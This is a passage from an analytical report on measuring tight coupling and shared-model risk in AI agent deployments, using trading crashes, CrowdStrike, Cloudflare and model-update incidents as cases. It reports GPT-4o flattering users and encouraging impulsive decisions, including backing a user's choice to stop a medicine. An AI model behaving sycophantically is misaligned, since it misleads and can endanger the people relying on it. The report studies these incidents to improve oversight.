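The Good-Turing estimate assumes a stable system, in which each pattern is as likely in the next run as it was in earlier ones. A model update can break this assumption. Suppose that after an update the policy agent consults the accounts database in one run out of five, which it never did before. The first run after the update then has at least a 20% chance of showing a new pattern, but the estimate from the old records is still 3%.

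Adding the new runs to the old ones could make the estimate more misleading. If 40 of the next 200 runs show the same new pattern and the rest show only common ones, there will still be 60 patterns seen once, now in 2,200 runs. The estimate will fall to 2.7% even though the system has just started behaving in a new way.

The company should therefore start a new count after each update. But if it gets a new model every month and can record only 2,000 runs a month, its guarantee will never be better than 11 percentage points. It could learn faster by giving the same past requests to the old and new models in a test copy of the system and counting the patterns that only the new model produces. Some of these will appear by chance, so it should also run the old model twice to see how much its patterns vary without an update.

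Forecasts can be wrong when a system changes its behaviour during a test. Böhme's fuzzer did this by keeping inputs that had led to something new and producing variations on them. After ten minutes it had reached 70.5% of the statements in the program's code, and a related statistical method predicted it would reach 71.7% by fifteen minutes. It actually reached 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts were within about one percentage point, so the method worked well except when the fuzzer suddenly found a way into new parts of the program. Agents that learn from earlier runs could make similar jumps.

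Shared memory is a problem even without an update. Böhme says the statistics can handle programs that behave randomly, but for programs in which one test changes the conditions for the next, he suggests restoring the whole system to exactly the same state before each test. If the refund agents share a memory, this would erase the notes through which they affect one another over time. It might be better to treat a whole day's work, starting from an empty memory, as a single run. Each run would then include interactions that develop over a day, but the company would need more than five years to collect 2,000 runs unless it ran many copies of the system at once.

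Tests also can't reveal interactions that their inputs never trigger. Böhme's example is a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low, which a fuzzer will miss if it can't simulate a low battery. Records of real use avoid some of this problem, but they may contain too few runs to show the rarest interactions. An interaction that happens once in 100,000 runs has about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000, but a company that handles a million requests a year should expect it about ten times a year.

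The objection therefore holds for any score that comes only from the designers' graph. It is weaker against traced links and Good-Turing estimates, because neither requires anyone to foresee the interactions, and a company can use both before an accident. They work best for fairly common unforeseen interactions in a deployment that stays the same for a long time. A low estimate offers little reassurance about rare interactions, or in the first days after a model update.

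## Does the speed of AI agents measure tight coupling?

The speed of an AI agent is a poor measure of tight coupling because it doesn't show whether anyone has time to stop a fault. One agent might write a thousand letters in a minute, but if they are held overnight, a clerk has hours to read them and catch a mistake. Another might work for ten minutes and then delete a customer's files without warning. The second agent is slower but more tightly coupled. Tight coupling means a lack of slack, so a measure has to compare how fast a fault spreads with how fast people or safety devices can respond.

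### The response ratio

The response ratio makes this comparison:

*response ratio = time to notice, decide and stop ÷ time until irreversible harm*

Both times start when the fault occurs. There is time to prevent the harm if the ratio is below 1, but not if it is above 1. The ratio was devised for this report from Perrow's idea of slack and has not been shown to predict accidents.

Suppose the refund company's agents take eight steps of 15 seconds each to send a refund, and the company can't recover the money once it is sent. If something goes wrong at the start, the harm is irreversible after 2 minutes. Staff need 10 minutes to notice the fault, 4 to decide what to do and 2 to stop the agents, or 16 minutes in all. The response ratio is 16/2 = 8. If the company holds each payment for 30 minutes before the last step, the harm is irreversible only after 32 minutes, and the ratio falls to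 0.5.

| Design | Time until harm | Time to stop | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps of 15 seconds | 2 minutes | 16 minutes | 8 |
| Agents half as fast | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 4 |
| Agents 2.5 times as fast | 48 seconds | 16 minutes | 20 |
| Original speed with a 30-minute hold | 32 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.5 |
| 2.5 times as fast with a 30-minute hold | 30.8 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.52 |
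| Original speed with a hold, at night | 32 minutes | 3 hours | 5.6 |

Speed hardly matters when the hold is in place, but it matters a great deal otherwise. Without a hold, the company would have to slow every step to 2 minutes to bring the ratio down to 1.

The hold helps only if staff can see the mistake before the money leaves. If they rely on complaints from customers who haven't been paid correctly, a longer hold delays the complaints too, and the ratio stays above 1. The last row of the table shows why the company should report the ratio for nights and weekends separately rather than rely on an average. It should also report the share of test faults that did their harm before anyone stopped them.

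### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The best-documented cases of fast faults come from automated trading. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission.

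The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, describes the loop this created, in which the sales raised the volume and the program responded by selling faster. High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them again, which raised the volume further without finding buyers who wanted to keep them. The company had once sold as many contracts partly by hand and partly with other programs that also considered price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while this one took 20 minutes.

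Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, report that the E-Mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, orders to buy were below 1% of their level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, described a final drop of 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. According to the regulators' account, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. The E-Mini gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

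The response ratio for the crash depends on the event from which time is measured. A person who needed five minutes to act would have had a ratio of about 0.4 from the start of the sale, but 600 from the start of the final half-second drop. Both figures are correct, but they describe different faults. Even 0.4 may be too optimistic, because the market was already unusually volatile that afternoon and a further fall at 2:35 wouldn't have looked like a fault.

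The fund's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it ran until 2:51, when prices were rising. It must therefore have sold the remaining 40,000 or so in under six minutes, more than twice as fast as during the crash. Someone who measured only the program's speed would have judged the recovery more dangerous than the crash.

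Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could. The pause covered only the E-Mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. An analyst who drew the system's boundary around the E-Mini would have seen the pause work perfectly and missed the investors who sold shares at a fraction of their value.

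### Did trading halts work?

The recovery after the five-second pause suggests that the pause helped, but prices might have recovered anyway. Later rules produced many more pauses to study. From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. From April 2013, this was gradually replaced by a "limit up-limit down" rule, which paused trading whenever the price moved more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes.

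*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2015) compares 1,513 pauses on NASDAQ between 2010 and 2014 with similar price movements from before the pause rules existed. This helps separate the effect of a pause from that of the movement that triggered it. Pauses tended to break price trends and helped traders find a new price. But they also increased volatility, beforehand and for up to half an hour afterwards, and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. One explanation is that traders rush to act when they see a halt coming.

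Hautsch and Horvath suggest that having a pause rule matters more than how long the pauses last. Traders were more willing to bet against a price trend when they knew a pause would protect them, and their orders settled at a new level soon after a pause began. This finding probably doesn't apply to the refund company, because trading programs can revise their orders within seconds, while a clerk who needs 16 minutes to stop a payment gains almost nothing from a five-second hold.

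The other evidence is mixed. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, brief price swings were rarer under limit up-limit down than before shares had any such limits. This is encouraging, though the two periods may have differed in other ways. Whether limit up-limit down worked better than the first rule depended on the method of analysis.

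On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in many exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds that trade like shares. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a jump in trading volume and a retreat by the traders who normally supply orders. FactSet, citing the SEC, notes that 60% of the day's limit up-limit down halts came while prices were rising from their lows, so many of them interrupted a recovery. The ICI, a trade body for investment funds, complained that exchanges added to the confusion by reopening trading in different ways. Kirilenko and colleagues had recommended short pauses with coordinated reopening.

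A company that holds its agents' work needs a plan for releasing it. If 400 refunds are held during an investigation and then all go out at once, staff will have no time to check whether the fault is gone. The company could also hold large payments for longer than small ones. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* describes a similar rule for market-wide trading halts in the US, which normally last 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13%, but the rest of the day when it falls 20%.

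### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, had no automatic pause on the program that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), on 1 August 2012 one of Knight's servers began sending orders without stopping. A technician had missed that server when installing new code on a group of eight, so it still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signalled to the old code that an order was complete, and it never retested the code. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so the old code ran again on the missed server.

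In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight acquired about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them, or roughly $10 million a minute. The losses did not become irreversible at any single moment, so an analyst has to choose a limit. If the limit is $46 million and the losses built up evenly, Knight had about four and a half minutes to respond and took 45, a response ratio of 10.

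The speed of the orders explains only part of this. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. If someone had read the first e-mail and needed half an hour to fix the server, the ratio would have been about 0.3. The program would then have been loosely coupled, at least for this fault, even though it ran just as fast.

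Senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that received the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At the average rate, the positions would have passed that limit in about a second, so an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all the damage.

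Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well. A company should therefore measure its response time up to the point when the fault stops. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff searched for the cause while the orders kept going out.

### How closely do people watch AI agents?

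Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people supervised agents in late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025. That threshold rose to 45 minutes by early January, then fell somewhat.

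These figures measure how long agents run, but not how long a fault takes to do harm or how long a user takes to stop it. An agent may edit a copy of a program for 45 minutes without doing irreversible harm, or delete the only copy in a few seconds.

The figures on approval are more useful. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had stopped approving each action and instead watched for trouble. This changes the coupling, because an agent that needs approval has to wait, which gives the user time to prevent any harm she recognises. If she only watches, she has to interrupt the agent before it does the harm. A later Anthropic study found that average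 use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, which is a long time to stay alert.

Interruption rates don't show whether people stepped in soon enough. Users also interrupted for many reasons. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Such stops can serve as a hold if they come at the right moments.

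Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but this is an upper limit, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Even so, if irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a job with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they are probably concentrated in certain jobs.

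Anthropic can't link these separate actions into complete jobs, so it doesn't know how long its customers' agents work before they do something irreversible. A company that runs its own agents could find out by planting harmless faults in a test copy of the system at random times, then measuring how long staff take to stop the agents and how soon the harm would have occurred. These tests wouldn't depend on the company's accident history, and other companies could repeat them with the same kind of fault.

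### What the ratio leaves out

The response ratio mainly measures whether delay is possible, which is one item on Perrow's list for tight coupling. It doesn't show whether the steps have to follow a fixed sequence. Suppose two agents, each with a ratio of 0.5, are moving customer records to new databases. Staff can pause the first at any point and resume it the next day. If they stop the second halfway, neither the old database nor the new one works. The second system is more tightly coupled, even though staff have plenty of time to stop it.

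The ratio also doesn't measure whether substitutes for an agent are available. Staff who have no other way to do the agent's work may take longer to decide to stop it, which raises the ratio, but the ratio doesn't measure what happens to the work after the agent is stopped. It also doesn't measure how many deployments a fault affects, which matters when a faulty model update spreads before anyone detects it.

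The ratio is harder to apply to slow harms. An agent that summarises medical notes might leave out a few allergies each week. If a patient is seriously harmed after six months and the hospital would have taken a year to notice the omissions, the ratio is 2, compared with 8 for the refund company's two-minute fault. The lower ratio doesn't make the omissions less serious. If nobody would ever notice them, the ratio is infinite, however slow the agent is.

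A company's own records will tend to hide this problem, because the company can calculate response times only for faults that somebody noticed. A hospital that found ten omissions within a day and missed another ninety would record an excellent response time. Planting faults would help here too, because the hospital would know which ones its staff missed.

### Keeping capacity in reserve

Response times also get longer when people are busy. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, recommends preserving "capacity for maneuver", which means adapting before a system is too saturated to respond to anything more. Woods draws on a review of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, automated systems compensated for each other's faults until it was even harder for the crew to recover the aircraft, then handed over control late and abruptly. Faults could also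 speed up events and produce so many alerts that the crew missed the important ones.

A simple calculation shows how quickly spare capacity can disappear. Suppose one person handles the refund company's alerts, and each takes 16 minutes on average. If alerts arrive at random and vary in how long they take, the standard formula for a queue gives:

*average response time = 16 minutes ÷ (1 − share of time the person is busy)*

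With one alert an hour, she is busy 27% of the time, and the average response takes about 22 minutes. With three an hour, she is busy 80% of the time, and the average response takes 80 minutes. This raises the ratio from about 0.7 to 2.5, even with the 30-minute hold. False alarms add to her workload just as real faults do.

The ratio reaches 1 when she is busy half the time, at just under two alerts an hour. If her manager waits until she looks overworked before finding a second person, many payments will have gone out before anyone checks them. The company could instead set a rule that pauses new refunds whenever alerts exceed 1.5 an hour and resumes them only when someone is free to handle the next fault.

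## Does the spread of model updates measure tight coupling?

The speed at which updates spread can help measure tight coupling among deployments that share a supplier, but only when compared with how long people take to notice a fault. An update that takes four days to reach everyone leaves plenty of slack if someone notices a fault within an hour, but none if nobody notices for ten days. People usually notice quickly when a fault crashes their computers, but they can take weeks to notice a fault in how an AI model behaves.

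### How a change reaches users

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Developers can request an OpenAI model called chat-latest, a name that refers to a model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released chat-latest in May 2026 and changed the model behind it in June, August and October. One name can also refer to two models at once. From 6 August 2026, ChatGPT used a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two versions only by their month of release.

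A customer can avoid most such changes by staying on a fixed version. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises to keep the model behind each ID the same and to give any updated version a new ID. But Anthropic can still change the software around the model, such as its safety filters and the program that sends requests to servers, which occasionally changes the model's behavior slightly. A fixed version also lasts only until the provider shuts it down, and OpenAI may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models.

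Updating a software package can also change which model is used. In Claude Code, users can choose a model by a short name such as "opus". Anthropic has changed which models these names refer to between versions of the program, so a routine update may also switch the model. A company that installs updates automatically could get a new model without anyone there deciding to change it.

### Three indicators

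Three indicators describe the spread of a faulty update:

- The half-spread time is how long the update takes to reach half of the deployments.
- Exposure before detection is the share of deployments that the update has reached by the time someone notices the fault.
- The time to undo is how long the provider then takes to remove the fault everywhere.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 deployments to update. It could update them all within an hour, or it could use a staged release, in which a small group gets the update first and the provider stops if something goes wrong. In the six-hour plan below, 1% of deployments update immediately, and the rest wait six hours and then update within an hour. In the four-day plan, 1% update immediately, 10% have the update after one day, 50% after three days and all after four.

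| Release plan | Half-spread time | Fault noticed after | Exposure before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone within an hour | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 10,000 (100%) |
| Six-hour plan | 6.5 hours | 3 hours | 100 (1%) |
| Four-day plan | 3 days | 3 hours | 100 (1%) |
| Four-day plan | 3 days | 10 days | 10,000 (100%) |

The four-day plan would look safest if we judged by half-spread time alone, but the plan doesn't protect anyone from a fault that takes ten days to notice.

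Staging can also delay detection, because a small group is less likely to show a rare fault. If a fault appears in one deployment out of 1,000, a group of 100 deployments has only about a 10% chance of including one with the fault. The provider would need a group of about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The provider should therefore measure how quickly it notices faults in the early group, because it may notice them much sooner once everyone has the update.

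These indicators cover one of Perrow's signs of tight coupling, whether delay is possible. They partly cover another, whether a substitute is available, because the old version can replace a faulty new one. But they describe coupling between a provider and its customers, not inside each deployment. If two companies receive the same bad update and only one has staff who check each answer before using it, that company has more slack, which the response ratio would show. The half-spread time has the advantage that a provider can measure it for every update, without waiting for an accident.

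### Two faults that people noticed at once

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update containing faulty data that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

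CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, starting with its own staff and then customers who had agreed to go early. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update contained data about new attack methods, which CrowdStrike sent separately and without staging, so customers who had kept an older version could still receive it. An analyst who looked only at the rules for new versions would have greatly overestimated these customers' slack.

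CrowdStrike stopped the spread in little more than an hour by withdrawing the update, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) compares the number of Windows computers running Falcon that were online with the number before the update. The number was back above 97% of its earlier level by 24 July. By 29 July, nearly 11 days after the update, it was at about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

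Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a program. The model needs a file that lists its input features. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a database change added duplicates that pushed the file over a limit of 200 features, and the software that carried the traffic failed.

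The timeline in Cloudflare (2025) puts the first customer errors at 11:28 UTC, though the report mentions failures from 11:20 elsewhere. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but staff initially suspected an attack and weren't confident that the file was responsible until 13:37. They sent out a correct file at 14:30 and had restored every service by 17:06. The three-minute detection time therefore makes the response look much faster than it was. A provider should also report how far an update has spread by the time staff can stop it.

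Cloudflare had rolled out the database change in stages. While only part of the database had been updated, some of the new files were good and others were bad, and each one went to the whole network. Websites failed, recovered and failed again, which made the problem look more like an attack. Staging a change to one part of a system may not protect the parts that depend on it, and it can make a fault harder to diagnose.

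The fault was also much less obvious to customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software. They saw no errors, but the model gave all their visitors a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people.

### Faults that took days or weeks to notice

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according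 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them would have used it that weekend.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users first, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. A longer trial might not have helped, because the company was mainly measuring whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so the fault could look like a success.

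Anthropic took longer to find a fault that began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers and getting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

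This case also shows why an exposure figure needs a clear unit, since a problem that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at the original rate of 0.8% of requests, someone who made 50 requests would have had a 33% chance of this if each request carried the same independent risk.

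The table compares the four faults, with all times measured from when each one began to reach customers.

| Fault | Someone noticed a problem | Provider began to remove the fault | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike crashes | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days |
| Cloudflare outage | 3 minutes | About 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| GPT-4o flattery | About 3 days | Over 3 days | About 5 days |
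| Claude's misdirected requests | 3 to 4 weeks for Anthropic to investigate | 30 days | 44 days |

Waiting six hours after updating the first 1% would probably have protected most of CrowdStrike's customers, but it would have done little for users of GPT-4o or Claude. Providers should therefore report exposure before detection separately for crashes and changes in behaviour.

Automated monitoring can shorten the delay for some changes in behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because its tools had detected more flagged content. But in January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking at one setting and took 25 days to correct the mistake.

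It isn't always clear whether a change is a fault. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions also fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published these results on the day of the update, so it didn't have to detect the changes later. The update might have pleased someone who used ChatGPT to plan meals but not someone who used it to check drug doses.

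### Fast updates also spread repairs

Slow updates aren't always safer. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out their files quickly because attackers often change their methods. The repair also spread through Cloudflare's network as quickly as the fault had, and most services were working again within six minutes of staff stopping the bad files. Anthropic released its fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own service until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September.

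A simple calculation can show when a provider should delay sending an update to every deployment. Suppose an update repairs a security flaw in 10,000 deployments, and attackers break into 1% of the unrepaired ones each day. If 100 deployments get the update first and the other 9,900 wait a day, the delay allows about 99 break-ins. But if the update has a serious fault that the early group reveals within the day, the delay protects 9,900 deployments from it. If a faulty update harms a deployment as much as a break-in does, the provider should wait when the chance of such a fault is more than 99/9,900, or 1%. If the early group would reveal only half of these faults in time, the chance of a serious fault has to be above 2%.

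Pinning a model version involves a similar trade-off. On 25 September 2026, three days after it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault that had made them worse at understanding images. It kept the same model names, so customers got the repair without switching models. When a repair comes only with a new model ID, customers keep the fault until they switch.

A slow release and a fast rollback are probably safest for most updates, so an analyst should measure release time and rollback time separately. A provider that needs four days to release an update and an hour to withdraw it has more slack than one that needs four days for each. But returning to the old model doesn't reverse what people did on the faulty model's advice. Infobae notes that during the GPT-4o episode, a Reddit user described how ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

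### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can often time an obvious fault themselves. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, puts the start of the failures at about 11:30 UTC, close to Cloudflare's own figure. For less obvious faults, outsiders mostly depend on what the provider publishes. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of public notices about the Claude faults, gives the exact time of each notice. These times show when Anthropic told the public, but not when its staff first knew.

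Exposure before detection is harder to work out because it requires the total number of deployments. More than eight million devices crashed, but calculating the share affected would require the number of computers that ran Falcon. Half-spread times have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, in 2025 the company typically moved short names to a new model within a week, but an outsider would also need to know how many customers used short names instead of fixed versions.

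Announcements can give a rough idea of the stages of a release. In October 2026, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users first and to free users a day later, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, so although the release looks staged, a fault found only in Luna wouldn't have shown up among paying users on the first day.

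It can be difficult even to tell which model is in use. In November 2026, Google stopped showing the name of the Gemini model at the top of AI Mode, its search service, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026). OpenAI doesn't let developers see the probabilities that GPT-6 Astra assigns to possible next words, though seeing them would make small changes to the model easier to detect.

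Customers can run their own tests. A company that asks a model the same 200 questions every day and compares the answers could quickly detect a switch to a noticeably different model. But this test would probably have missed the early weeks of Anthropic's fault. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, only one or two of the 200 questions would have gone to the wrong servers each day, and Claude might have answered those correctly anyway.

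## What does it show that many deployments share the same few models?

If many deployments share a few models, a single fault or outage can affect many of them at once. But market shares don't show how quickly a company could switch to another model, or how likely different models are to fail together. Tests have found that models from rival companies often make the same mistakes.

Sharing a model can increase both interactive complexity and tight coupling, Perrow's two dimensions. It adds to interactive complexity because the model is a common-mode connection with a very high out-degree, meaning that very many deployments depend on it. It also tightens coupling if those deployments have no other model to switch to. A concentration figure alone can't separate these effects. Two industries could rely equally on the same models, but the one where no company has a tested backup would be more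 tightly coupled than the one where every company does.

### Counting models

The effective number of models is a simple measure of concentration:

*effective number of models = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared market shares)*

Four models with equal shares have an effective number of 4. If their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the effective number is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3.

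The answer depends on what counts as separate. Suppose that, of four models, the two largest derive from one base model, those two and the smallest run on one cloud provider's computers, and one contractor tests all four.

| What the analyst counts | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3.3 |
| Base models | 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.9 |
| Cloud providers | 80%, 20% | 1.5 |
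| Testing contractors | 100% | 1.0 |

Each row shows how much of the market a different kind of fault could affect. An analyst who reports only the first row would miss that a flaw in the data used to train the base model could affect 70% of the market, and that a power failure at the larger cloud provider could affect 80%.

The shares also need a unit, such as deployments, requests or spending. It would be better to calculate the effective number separately for deployments with similar hazards, such as those that recommend drug doses.

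### Who uses what?

Outsiders can rarely find out what share of deployments uses each model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 2021 showing that HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, had 700 corporate customers, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. It also cites an estimate that between five and ten prominent vendors sold the algorithms that American colleges use to manage enrolment. These figures show that organisations often share a vendor, but they don't give each vendor's market share.

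Knowing even one model's market share would narrow the range. If the largest model has 40% of the market and nothing else is known, the effective number must be between 2.8 and 6.25. It is lowest if two other models have 40% and 20%, and highest if the remaining 60% is spread over a very large number of tiny models.

A customer may know its vendor without knowing which model the vendor uses or where that model came from. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They could look up the base architecture of open models on Hugging Face, but such details were often missing for proprietary ones. They found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but they knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. A company that used one as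 a backup for the other would have had very little protection from mistakes, even with two suppliers.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's flagship model, Claude Fable 5, became unavailable three days after its launch. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 1 July. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

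The order took effect immediately, so customers had no time to prepare. But it was a mild test of coupling, because few companies could have come to depend on a model within three days, and most could presumably go back to the one they had used before. A suspension after a year would have been much harder on companies that had adapted their instructions and tools to Fable 5 and stopped testing other models.

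A backup from another company might not have been safe either. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports Anthropic's claim that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities. If the government had applied its reasoning to GPT-5.5 too, a company using GPT-5.5 as a backup for Fable 5 would have lost both. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic began rerouting to Opus 4.8 any request that its new safety filter blocked. This works for a single blocked request, but it wouldn't help if all of Anthropic's models were unavailable.

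Substitutes can also run short when everyone needs them at once. If the model with 40% of the market disappeared and its customers spread their requests over the other three, those three would have to handle 67% more requests. Losing the model with 10% would add only 11% to the load on the remaining three.

A company can measure its own slack by timing a switch to another model in a test copy of its system, including the time staff need to check the new model's work. If the refund company needs five days to switch but its customers can wait only two days for their money, it needs some other way to pay refunds for three days. This three-day gap can't be calculated from the effective number of models.

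### Different models, same mistakes

Deployments that share a model don't always fail together, because they may give it different instructions and data. To test how much shared components matter, Bommasani and colleagues divided the proportion of people whom every system fails by the proportion expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two hiring tools each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, we would expect 1% of applicants to be wrongly rejected by both. If 4% are, the ratio is 4.

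Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio on three datasets. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which surprised Bommasani and colleagues. Joint failures were more common when they trained only a simple final layer for each task than when they retrained the whole model. An effective number of 1.9 for base models could therefore exaggerate the risk if companies have retrained their versions heavily.

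Conversely, unrelated models can fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, Helm, the models' answers matched 60% of the time, compared with an expected 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, from Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. On Helm, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 points and higher accuracy added 5.0.

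Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. The better the models are, the larger the share of their recorded mistakes that will come from errors in the key.

Accurate models also agree more often simply because they are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (81% + 1%). A standard measure called error consistency calculates how much of the remaining agreement they achieve:

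*error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

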